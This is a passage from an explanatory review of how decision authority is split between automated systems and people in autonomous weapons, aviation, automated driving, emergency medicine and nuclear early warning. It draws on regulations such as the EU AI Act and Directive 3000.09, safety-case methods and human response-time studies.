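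Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that the experts had already set out "elements for an instrument", which campaigners wanted governments to turn into a protocol within a year. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a relatively short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a measure.

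Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law protecting people in war, argues that this makes the weapon's effects hard to predict and limit, and so makes it harder to obey the rules that protect civilians. It also objects on ethical grounds to letting sensors and software determine that a person dies. The ICRC wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it has recommended limits on the types of target, on where, for how long and on what scale they operate, and on their use near civilians. It has also recommended that a person be able to supervise the weapon and step in.

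US representatives have long argued that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons, that legal duties fall on people, not machines, and that autonomy can make attacks more precise and spare civilians. On this view, human judgement matters most when a commander decides to use a weapon in a given place for a given purpose, and constant supervision may add little or be impossible when the enemy is jamming communications. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 likewise calls for controllable AI and clear accountability under the constitutional chain of command.

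The ICRC and Directive 3000.09 come closest to agreeing on a ship's automatic missile defence. It fires at objects, for a short period and within a limited area, and an operator can stop it, so it meets most of the ICRC's limits. The directive also exempts it from senior review. The two disagree most about a drone that searches a district for enemy fighters and attacks them without further approval. The ICRC would ban it, however good its sensors, while the directive would require a senior review that could approve it. Better engineering could narrow the disagreement about predictability, but it would not resolve the ICRC's objection to machines that target people. A shared architecture would have to adopt one view or the other.

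### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is reorganising its use of autonomous systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for a new four-star command to begin operating. Its stated mission is to bring the armed forces and industry together to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems quickly. It covers supply and adaptation, but does not specify who may authorise an attack.

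The command doesn't exist yet. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can establish it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and its planned budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in Congress as uncertain.

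Its organisers propose that commanders in the Pacific and in Europe each choose their own mix of systems, and that competitions, exercises and performance in combat determine which ones expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The same drone could therefore serve under different rules of engagement in two theatres, even with a single organisation in charge of autonomy. Evidence from combat would also arrive after people had relied on the system, whereas aviation requires most of its evidence beforehand.

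### Who decides during operation

In American emergency care, the clinician formally decides whenever software only advises. The FDA has no general rule for disagreements between them. Other devices act within their own limits. A defibrillator can withhold a shock, and a closed-loop ventilator can change the oxygen supply within its settings until it reverts to its fallback. The rules provide the least guidance on handing a patient from one organisation to another. If an ambulance's monitor flags a heart attack and the hospital's software does not, both products may comply with their approvals, and local protocol has to determine whether the surgical team starts preparing.

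DCB0160 requires English hospitals and ambulance services to consider such hazards, but lets them choose how to address them. Two hospitals could give the same alert different authority over a nurse, and both could have a sound safety case. A nurse who works shifts at both would have to remember which rule applies at each.

Directive 3000.09 leaves the use of force to the judgement of commanders and operators. It requires that people be able to stop an operator-supervised weapon before it does unacceptable damage, but does not specify how many seconds they need or how many weapons one person may supervise. MIL-STD-882E and the British duty-holder system identify the person who accepts a risk, but that person may be far from the fighting and may have accepted the risk years earlier.

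Rules of engagement go further than any of these, because they specify what a particular unit may do now and who can change the order. They do not change automatically with the quality of the data. If jamming corrupts the radar picture while a battery is at "weapons free", the order stands until a commander learns of the problem and changes it.

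## The case for sharing methods but not authority rules

Aircraft engineers, device makers, hospital safety officers and weapons designers all list hazards, judge how bad each could be, collect evidence and record the risks that remain. They disagree about who should decide in an emergency, but they use much the same methods to show that their answer is safe. Supporters of the middle view conclude that sectors can share these methods and keep their own rules on authority. An ambulance service could learn from an airline how to investigate a near miss without adopting the airline's rule on when a machine's instruction outranks a person's.

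Some methods have already moved between fields. Carmakers adapted their standard ISO 26262 from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes the two as a foundation of functional safety in many fields. ISO 26262 keeps the general idea that greater risk demands greater rigour, but uses its own risk scale, designed around ordinary drivers.

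### How a safety case works

The safety case is probably the easiest of these methods to share across fields. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. As under the UN driving rules, the people who write it support a claim with arguments and evidence, and they should also look for anything that would defeat the argument. For example, a safety case could argue that a self-driving cart is acceptably safe for carrying blood samples along a hospital's corridors at 1 metre per second.

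| Part | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The cart will not run into anyone between the wards and the laboratory |
| Argument | It detects people 4 metres away and stops within 0.7 metres, so it always has room to stop |
| Evidence | Measured stopping distances, and 300 trial runs at a dummy without a collision |
| Possible defeaters | A wet floor; a person who steps out of a doorway just ahead |

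At 1 metre per second, the cart travels 0.2 metres in the 0.2 seconds it takes to respond. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes another 1² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.5 metres, for a total of 0.7. A wet floor that halved the braking would raise the total to 1.2 metres, still well within 4. But the argument fails if a patient steps out half a metre ahead, because the cart could not stop in time even on a dry floor. The hospital could fix this by limiting the cart to 0.5 metres per second near doors and corners, so that it could stop in 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres in the wet.

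The trials are weaker evidence than they look, because 300 runs without a collision only put the 95% upper limit on the collision rate at about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. At that rate, a cart that met 100 people a day would hit about one of them daily, so the argument has to depend mainly on the measured stopping distances.

The hospital might add that a porter watching a screen can stop the cart. That claim needs its own evidence that the porter would notice the patient in time. Boeing made a similar claim when it assumed that crews would counter MCAS. The method doesn't settle whether the porter or the cart should have final authority, but whoever makes that choice has to defend it.

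### General methods from York

Researchers at the University of York have published general versions of this process for autonomous systems. AMLAS (2021) covers a single machine-learning component in six stages, each of which adds a piece to the safety case. Developers first work out what the component must do to control the hazards of the whole system, which for the cart might be to detect anyone within 4 metres. They turn this into measurable requirements, such as a detection rate for people in wheelchairs, and show that their data include enough such people. They then train the model, test it on data not used in its development, and check that it still performs once installed in the cart.

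SACE, from 2022, covers the whole system in its surroundings. Its eight stages start with the operating context and its hazardous scenarios, then move through a concept of safe operation to requirements, design, failures and verification. In one stage, developers have to show how the system will recognise that it has left the conditions its designers planned for and how it will then stay safe, for instance by stopping or handing over to a person. In 2025 York researchers combined the two methods with an argument about ethics in their "BIG argument" (balanced, integrated and grounded), which they also apply to general-purpose AI models.

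None of these methods specifies when a machine should take over, so a hospital and a carmaker could both follow SACE faithfully and arrive at opposite rules.

Methods can also be less general than they seem. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* summarises a review by Silva Neto and colleagues, who selected 329 publications on AI safety assurance from 5,090 references and found no unified framework. Work on self-driving cars dominated the sample and may not suit aviation, where verification is stricter. Schnitzer and colleagues developed a method that breaks concerns such as mislabelled data into testable requirements, and tried it on a driverless regional train. Several concerns had no universal measure, so developers had to rely on expert judgement.

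### Sectors that argue and sectors that comply

Some regulators ask developers to make their own case for safety. Others set requirements and ask for proof that the product meets them.

| Setting | Main way of showing safety |
|---|---|
| British defence equipment | Safety case |
| European railway signalling | Safety case, within detailed standards |
| English health IT | Safety cases from both manufacturer and hospital |
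| UN automated driving rules | Safety case, with audits and tests |
| Airliners | Compliance with certification requirements |
| US cars | Manufacturer's own certification against federal standards |
| US medical devices | Equivalence to an existing device, or evidence of safety and effectiveness |
| US weapons | Hazard analysis, testing and formal acceptance of risk |

The division isn't strict. Aircraft developers also assemble extensive evidence, which some engineers call a safety case, and the FDA has recommended safety cases to makers of infusion pumps.

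Set requirements are easier to check than a safety case, but they cover only the hazards someone foresaw. A safety case can deal with a new kind of system, though it depends heavily on the people who write and review it. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that those involved had assumed an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

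### The EU AI Act as a common rule

The European Union's AI Act attempts to set common rules for many sectors. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems cover areas such as risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be classed as high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that existing EU product law covers and that needs an outside assessment, or because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses.

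The text of the oversight requirement, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, calls for systems that people can oversee effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
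- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 gives people the power to override, but it does not specify how much time they need or what should happen when the person is wrong. The stop requirement also depends on halting being safe, which it may not be for a ventilator or an aircraft in flight. Legislators wrote one concrete authority rule. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, two competent people must each confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Developers and users have to work out the details for everything else.

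The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) covers emergency calls, dispatch and patient triage. It classes as high-risk programs that sort emergency calls by urgency, assistants that listen for signs of a life-threatening condition, and software that orders the queue in an emergency department. A program that only transcribes a call and picks out keywords is excluded because it does not evaluate the call. The distinction is slight, since a transcript that highlights "not breathing" may influence a call handler as much as an explicit warning.

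Human intervention does not by itself take a system out of scope, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. One of the draft's high-risk examples is a tool that flags urgent calls in a queue while a human call-taker makes the decision. Even a program that only finds the nearest ambulance, which the FDA probably does not regulate, would be high-risk in Europe if it used AI. A law that applies across sectors can therefore cover dangerous software that a sector regulator misses, which counts against leaving everything to the sectors.

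These requirements do not apply yet. Lawmakers had set a general starting date of 2 August 2026, but in July they postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, they did so because of late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. A triage program that counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment falls under the product date, so the requirements for it would apparently start eight months later than those for a simpler program that only orders the queue.

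### Where sector law takes over

For aircraft, cars, trains and ships, the Act works mainly by changing other laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that these products follow their own sector's requirements and procedures, and that sector laws will in time incorporate requirements matching the Act's. For aviation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* reproduces the wording added to seven articles of the main aviation law. Under this wording, the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission writes detailed rules on AI safety components. Existing aviation authorities keep their powers, and EASA's proposed AI specifications are part of this process. A duty to take a requirement into account is weaker than a duty to apply it, so aviation can adapt the common rules to its own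 methods.

The Act governs medical devices more directly, but sector law may still displace part of it. The July amendments let the Commission limit duties that duplicate existing product law, provided that the overall protection stays the same. They also moved machinery from the group that the Act governs directly to the group that includes aircraft. EU lawmakers thus gave sector law a larger role before the common requirements had applied to anyone.

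The Act excludes AI that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* explains that legislators considered public international law the more appropriate framework, and that EU treaties leave national security to member states. A triage program built only for military field hospitals would therefore be exempt unless it was also sold to civilian hospitals. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, the political scientist Justinas Lingevičius warns that the exemption leaves military AI largely unregulated while the line between military and civilian AI is blurring.

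### Checklists in the operating theatre

Medicine has borrowed methods from aviation for decades, so there is a record of how methods transfer between sectors. Pilots adopted written checklists in the 1930s, after a prototype Boeing bomber crashed because its crew had left the controls locked. The World Health Organization later developed a 19-item checklist for surgery. The team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the theatre, to confirm details such as the patient's identity and whether they have received antibiotics.

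Haynes and colleagues tested the surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2009. In 2014 the same journal published Urbach and colleagues' study of Ontario, where the province had required hospitals to publicly report their checklist use.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
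| Design | Before and after, no control group | Before and after, no control group |
| Hospitals | 8 volunteers | 101 |
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (adjusted) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (adjusted) |

Neither change in Ontario was large enough to rule out chance. The margin of error on deaths ran from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise. Ontario may therefore have benefited modestly, but it did not see the near-halving of deaths found in the 2009 study.

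Lucian Leape, a surgeon who wrote an editorial alongside the Ontario study, suspected that many teams had ticked the boxes without having the conversations. The hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but nobody had observed the teams. The eight volunteer hospitals in the 2009 study had introduced the checklist with local leaders and training, while Ontario's hospitals were obeying a mandate, and Urbach and colleagues studied only the first three months after each hospital adopted it. Ontario's patients also had less to gain because their death rate was already lower. This fits the 2009 results, in which the death rate at the four hospitals in richer countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. The 2009 study may instead have overstated the benefit, because without a control group it could not separate the checklist's effect from other improvements.

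A later result favours the explanation about training. In 2017 Haynes and colleagues reported on a voluntary programme in South Carolina that helped hospitals adapt the checklist and coach their teams. In the 14 hospitals that completed it, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years. In the other 44 it rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. This is only suggestive, because hospitals that finish a voluntary programme may well already be better run. But a checklist seems to work only with training and teamwork around it. If so, a health ministry that ordered hospitals to install a shared authority layer could expect the same trouble as Ontario.

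### Crew training and incident reports

In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was preoccupied with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members knew that fuel was low but did not warn him forcefully enough, and ten people died. Airlines responded with what became crew resource management, which trains junior crew members to speak up and captains to listen, but leaves the final decision with the captain.

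The US Veterans Health Administration adapted this training for surgical teams. Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that annual surgical deaths fell by 18% in 74 hospitals that had received it, compared with 7% in 34 that had not yet received it. The study was not randomised, and the programme also included briefings and checklists, so the results cannot show which part helped. It is still probably the best single example for the middle view, because surgical teams adopted a way of working from cockpits, apparently with some benefit, and no hospital had to adopt an airline's chain of command.

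Confidential incident reporting has transferred less well. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misread an approach chart. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has run a national reporting system for the FAA. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

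England set up a national system for patient safety incidents in 2003. It collected huge numbers of reports, but staff mostly reported to their own employer, with no body like NASA in between. Researchers who checked the notes of 1,006 admissions at one English hospital found that its reporting system had picked up only about one in six of the known incidents. Carl Macrae, who has studied both aviation and healthcare, argued in 2016 that healthcare had copied the collection of reports more than the investigations that make them useful. Part of the difficulty may be that the American system depends on a legal bargain between pilots and their regulator, which a hospital cannot reproduce by buying the same software.

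### Aviation, vehicles and medical devices on two continents

*A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems* (Borson and Xu, 2022) compares how the United States and Europe regulate three kinds of product. Borson and Xu argue that regulators will treat self-driving cars as cars and diagnostic AI as a medical device, regardless of what the two have in common. They attribute this to path dependence, which means that earlier choices make it hard to change course even when another course would be better.

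| Product | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The FAA certifies designs, production and individual aircraft | EASA certifies designs, and national authorities certify crews |
| Motor vehicles | Federal standards, with state law on negligence behind them | A national authority approves each model |
| Medical devices | The FDA reviews riskier devices before sale | Accredited bodies assess riskier devices, and makers certify the simplest |

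The overall structure of regulation differs more between aircraft and cars than between the two continents. Borson and Xu illustrate the consequences with the requirement that an autonomous system fail safely. For a drone, the FAA would probably set an outcome, such as carrying out a predetermined action when the radio link fails, and ask for tests or analysis to prove it. For a car, the federal government might specify equipment, such as two types of sensor, and let the manufacturer certify its own compliance. California already asked manufacturers to describe how a vehicle reacts outside its operational design domain.

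Borson and Xu describe their work as descriptive and predictive rather than a formal proof, and they wrote it before the Act and the UN driving rules. Their prediction has been fairly accurate. The UN rules grew out of the existing vehicle approval system, and the Act leaves aviation's regulatory system in place. The prediction fits ambulance dispatch less well, because the Act, a general AI law, covers it. Path dependence explains why sector rules persist, but it gives no reason to think that the sectors have divided authority well. Borson and Xu's own example is the QWERTY keyboard, which hardly anyone defends as the best layout.

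### The reply from supporters of a shared architecture

Supporters of a shared architecture can accept nearly all of this and still object that it provides no rule for the moment of decision. The hospital finishes its safety case before the cart enters the corridor and starts an incident report only once the patient is on the floor. The porter needs to know whether to intervene in the seconds between. Crew training doesn't solve this either, because it relies on everybody in the cockpit already knowing that the captain decides. Where nobody has settled who decides, teaching people to speak up may leave them better informed but still arguing.

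Supporters of shared methods answer that a proper safety case would have settled it. If the cart's safety depends on the porter, the hospital must state when the porter takes over and show that this works. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic" safety cases, which engineers would update with data from operation. These updates could show within days that porters were responding more slowly than the hospital had assumed. They would not reassign authority on a night when one porter was performing poorly, which a run-time system could at least try to do.

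Shared methods may be all that a single airline or air-defence unit needs from other sectors, because it can write its own authority rule, train everybody in it and change it after an incident. An ambulance crew handing a patient to a hospital has a harder problem, because neither AMLAS nor Article 14 determines whose rule applies during the handover.

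## Whether a person has time to decide

Any rule that gives a person the final word assumes that the person can use it in time. If there isn't enough time, requiring human approval either changes nothing, because the person approves whatever the machine proposes, or does harm, because the machine waits until it is too late to act. This is the first point on which the three views lead to different designs. Supporters of a shared architecture would calculate during operation whether the person has enough time, and move authority when they don't. Supporters of sector rules reply that each sector already knows roughly how long its own people take, and that a shared architecture would need those figures to be useful. People who would share only methods want every sector to measure response times the same way and then draw its own conclusions.

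The times range from a few seconds to more than half an hour.

| Situation | Time available | Time a person needs | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-air collision advisory | About 25 seconds to the closest approach | 5 seconds to begin responding | Advises |
| F-16 diving at the ground | Seconds | An unconscious pilot cannot respond | Takes over |
| Sleeping airline pilot who has to help in an emergency | Minutes or hours, depending on the failure | 20 minutes to recover from sleep under current guidance, and up to 35 in earlier research | Flies on autopilot |
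| Driver who has to take over from an automated lane-keeping system | Usually at least 10 seconds | 2.7 seconds on average, but about 26 for one driver | Slows and stops if the driver does not respond |
| Cardiac arrest in a public place | Minutes | Most bystanders cannot read a heart trace | Allows or withholds a shock |
| Simulated trauma case | 103 to 138 seconds | Nearly everyone answered in time | Informs or recommends |
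| Patriot missile engagement, Iraq, 2003 | Less than 10 seconds | Not measured | Can fire automatically |
| Nuclear missile attack | Less than 30 minutes | Not publicly measured | Detects and warns |

The third column mixes different kinds of evidence. The 5 seconds for pilots is a design assumption, the 20 minutes is a precaution in official guidance, and the figures for drivers come from experiments.

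### Pilots

A pilot who receives an advisory from the collision-avoidance system TCAS normally has time to follow it. A US Army aircraft manual, *TM 1-1510-225-10*, puts the closest approach about 25 seconds after a corrective advisory. The TCAS algorithms assume the pilot responds after 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g. If the advisory changes, they assume a delay of only 2.5 seconds, presumably because the crew is already alert.

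Suppose an advisory tells a pilot in level flight to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 7.6 metres per second. Accelerating at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft reaches that rate in about 3 seconds. A pilot who starts after 5 seconds will have climbed about 140 metres by the closest approach to the other aircraft, compared with about 64 metres for one who starts after 15 seconds. According to FAA guidance quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, a delayed response could "significantly decrease or negate" the advisory's protection.

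A fighter pilot may have no time to decide. A hard turn can drain blood from the brain and cause a blackout, after which the pilot may need about half a minute to fly normally again. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16s can recover the aircraft in the meantime. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts a crash from navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map. At the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, though a conscious pilot can override it.

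Air Combat Command lists a design rule that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up before then, so the system takes authority only when the pilot's margin for recovery is gone. It needs only the aircraft's position and the maneuvers the aircraft can still make, which avoids the difficult task of measuring whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or overloaded. This works because no pilot wants to hit the ground, so the right default is obvious.

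Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because the two counts, both undated, were made at different times. Before the system existed, the US Air Force lost many pilots in crashes into terrain. DefenceTalk quotes a count of 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind.

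The most convincing saves by the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) are those of unconscious pilots, because nobody can argue that they would have pulled up in time without help. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of them, a foreign trainee, meeting the system's testers. A count of saves leaves out the times when the system pulled up unnecessarily or failed to prevent a crash, so it cannot give an error rate. The US Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract to install such a system on its F-16s, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reports.

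Airliners raise a slower version of the problem. Manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the idea for EASA in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. Under the proposal, a pilot would rest for 120 to 150 minutes. Pilots may already take a "controlled rest", which EASA's guidance limits to 45 minutes. The guidance advises against giving the pilot control for 20 minutes afterwards, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking.

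Suppose the pilot at the controls falls ill while the second pilot is asleep, and a failure requires a decision within 10 minutes. If the second pilot needs 20 minutes to recover from sleep, the margin is 10 − 20 = −10 minutes, even before a briefing. The second pilot therefore cannot be relied on to make this decision, despite being on board.

The research project included two simulator experiments. In an Airbus A320 simulator, researchers studied sleep inertia, fatigue and boredom. They found that sleep inertia had no effect on crew performance when the rest had to end early, although earlier literature had suggested allowing up to 35 minutes for it. The crews did report difficulty working as a team again, partly because one pilot had just woken up and partly because that pilot had been out of touch with the flight for so long. The other experiment, in an A350 simulator, covered normal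 flight and failures. Most participants found it hard to keep to the fixed recovery period, and several called it unrealistic. A captain who wakes up to an emergency will probably want to join in at once.

The A320 result doesn't contradict the earlier literature, because few pilots took part and a small experiment can easily miss an effect that matters in a rare emergency. EASA concluded that the project could not sufficiently show that flying with one pilot in current cockpits is as safe as flying with two. It listed five concerns: detecting when a pilot is incapacitated, fatigue, sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checks, and physiological needs such as going to the toilet. EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology with two pilots at the controls before anyone considers removing one.

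### Drivers

A driver who has let the car drive itself needs time to notice a warning, put down a phone, look at the road and take the wheel. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average time to take over was 2.7 seconds, but averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a device.

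Drivers also vary in how long they need to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing was urgent. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A warning period based on the average would be too short for many people, so designers need to know how long the slowest drivers take.

Drivers may also take the wheel before they can drive well. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over. In 2013, Gold and colleagues found that drivers given 5 seconds' warning reacted faster than those given 7, but generally made worse decisions. Most takeover times therefore measure when a person acts, and may not show whether the person has understood the traffic.

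UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, generally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a demand to take over. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 360 metres in that time. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows down and stops. It may start this manoeuvre sooner after a severe failure, and it must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent.

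For an event the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway, the regulation requires a demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver never responds. Braking from 130 kilometres per hour at 4 metres per second squared takes another 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 metres, so the demand must come more than 520 metres beforehand. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have missed the 10-second limit, although an urgent alarm might have produced a faster response. The regulation can allow for such a driver because the car's fallback does not require a human response.

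### Defibrillators and trauma teams

Since the 1980s, rescuers have used automated defibrillators, which allow a shock only when they detect a heart rhythm that a shock can treat. With most models, the rescuer must then press a button to deliver it. Fully automatic models give a warning and deliver the shock themselves.

The machine has this power mainly because most bystanders could not interpret a heart trace even if they had an hour, so extra time would not give them a positive margin. The evidence for letting untrained people use the devices is strong. The Public Access Defibrillation trial, published in 2004, randomised 993 community sites such as shopping centres and apartment blocks. Volunteers at some sites learned resuscitation only, while those at others also had a defibrillator. With defibrillators, 30 of 128 people in cardiac arrest survived, compared with 15 of 107 without, and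 no device gave an inappropriate shock. The trial tested whether to provide the devices at all, so it does not show that a machine should overrule a paramedic who can read the trace.

Trauma teams have the knowledge bystanders lack, so software may help them most by organising what they know. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (*To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, 2025) tested this online with 35 surgeons, physicians and other practitioners from six US health systems. Each worked through 12 simulated cases based on real resuscitations of injured children and decided whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A recorded voice reported the findings over 73 to 108 seconds, and participants then had 30 seconds to finish.

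Three of the cases had no AI support, three had a display that collected the findings and highlighted abnormal ones, and six had the same display plus recommendations at the end. The AI was simulated, and the researchers deliberately made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
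| Information and recommendations, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the second result is clear enough to rule out chance. Neither kind of support made participants slower, and they ran out of time in only 8 of 816 decisions.

The recommendations themselves may not have caused the improvement. In about a third of decisions (134 of 408), the participant answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Participants changed a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues also found no detectable difference in accuracy between decisions with correct and incorrect recommendations, which is odd if people were relying on the advice. Some participants said that a conflicting recommendation made them stop and think, which could help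 even when the recommendation was wrong.

The experiment also shows that there can be too little time for a machine to make a well-informed recommendation before people decide. Participants gave about half of their first answers before hearing the results of the physical examination. An earlier recommendation would have reached more participants before they answered, but it would have been based on fewer findings. A hospital would have to find out when during a resuscitation a recommendation helps most, because giving clinicians more time to object would not solve this problem.

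### Incoming missiles and nuclear warning

Warships carry guns such as the Phalanx that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. If a missile approaches at 300 metres per second, a gun with a range of 2 kilometres has about 6.7 seconds to destroy it. If approval took 5 seconds, less than 2 seconds would remain. The crew may detect the missile earlier, but a commander can use that time better by deciding whether to switch on automatic mode than by approving each burst.

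Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress require at least 5 seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. The advocacy group would exempt time-critical defences and let commanders waive the rule when a mission requires it, provided Congress is notified. With this exemption, the rule would mostly affect attacks in which people could often take much longer than 5 seconds to decide.

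The 5-second figure comes partly from research on drivers. Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that people need at least about 3 seconds to build minimal awareness, and that gains diminish after about 7. It cites *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), by Lu, Coster and de Winter, who showed 34 people short animated clips of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Participants could place the surrounding cars fairly well after 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. Choosing a target means judging what something is and who is near it, which has little in common with placing cars on a motorway. The study's method could work for weapons operators, but finding the right number of seconds for them would take a separate experiment.

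In 2003 the crew of an American Patriot battery in Iraq had less than 10 seconds between detecting a British Tornado jet and hitting it. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the difference between automatic and manual modes is meaningless in so little time. If so, the group's own 5-second minimum would not give an operator real control either. The group calls this minimum a conservative floor and accepts that operators also need training and a display that explains the recommendation.

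Nuclear warning allows more time, but the decision is far harder to reverse. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) puts the time from launch to impact at less than 30 minutes. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster detection will give leaders more of that time to decide, but Amoroso and colleagues reply that officials would need time to check the AI's output, especially if it could make errors that a human analyst would not. If AI detected an attack 3 minutes sooner but its warnings took 5 minutes longer to check than those from older systems, leaders would have 2 minutes less to decide.

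RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) similarly argues that stability may depend on military warnings arriving no faster than people can understand them. In 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning on.

Some strategists have nevertheless proposed automating retaliation, because a surprise attack might destroy a country's leadership before it could respond. The Soviet system Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", partly automated it. Once somebody had switched the system on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them and could no longer communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Such a system might reduce the pressure on leaders to launch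 on an uncertain warning, because they would know that retaliation could follow without them.

Leaders might also automate a threat to make it more credible, because a person can back down at the last moment, while a computer will do so only if somebody has programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in *Out of the Loop*. In survey experiments, they showed British members of parliament and two samples of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO. Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more credible than ambiguous ones. All three surveys gave some, though inconsistent, evidence that a threat was more credible or effective when an automated system would carry it out.

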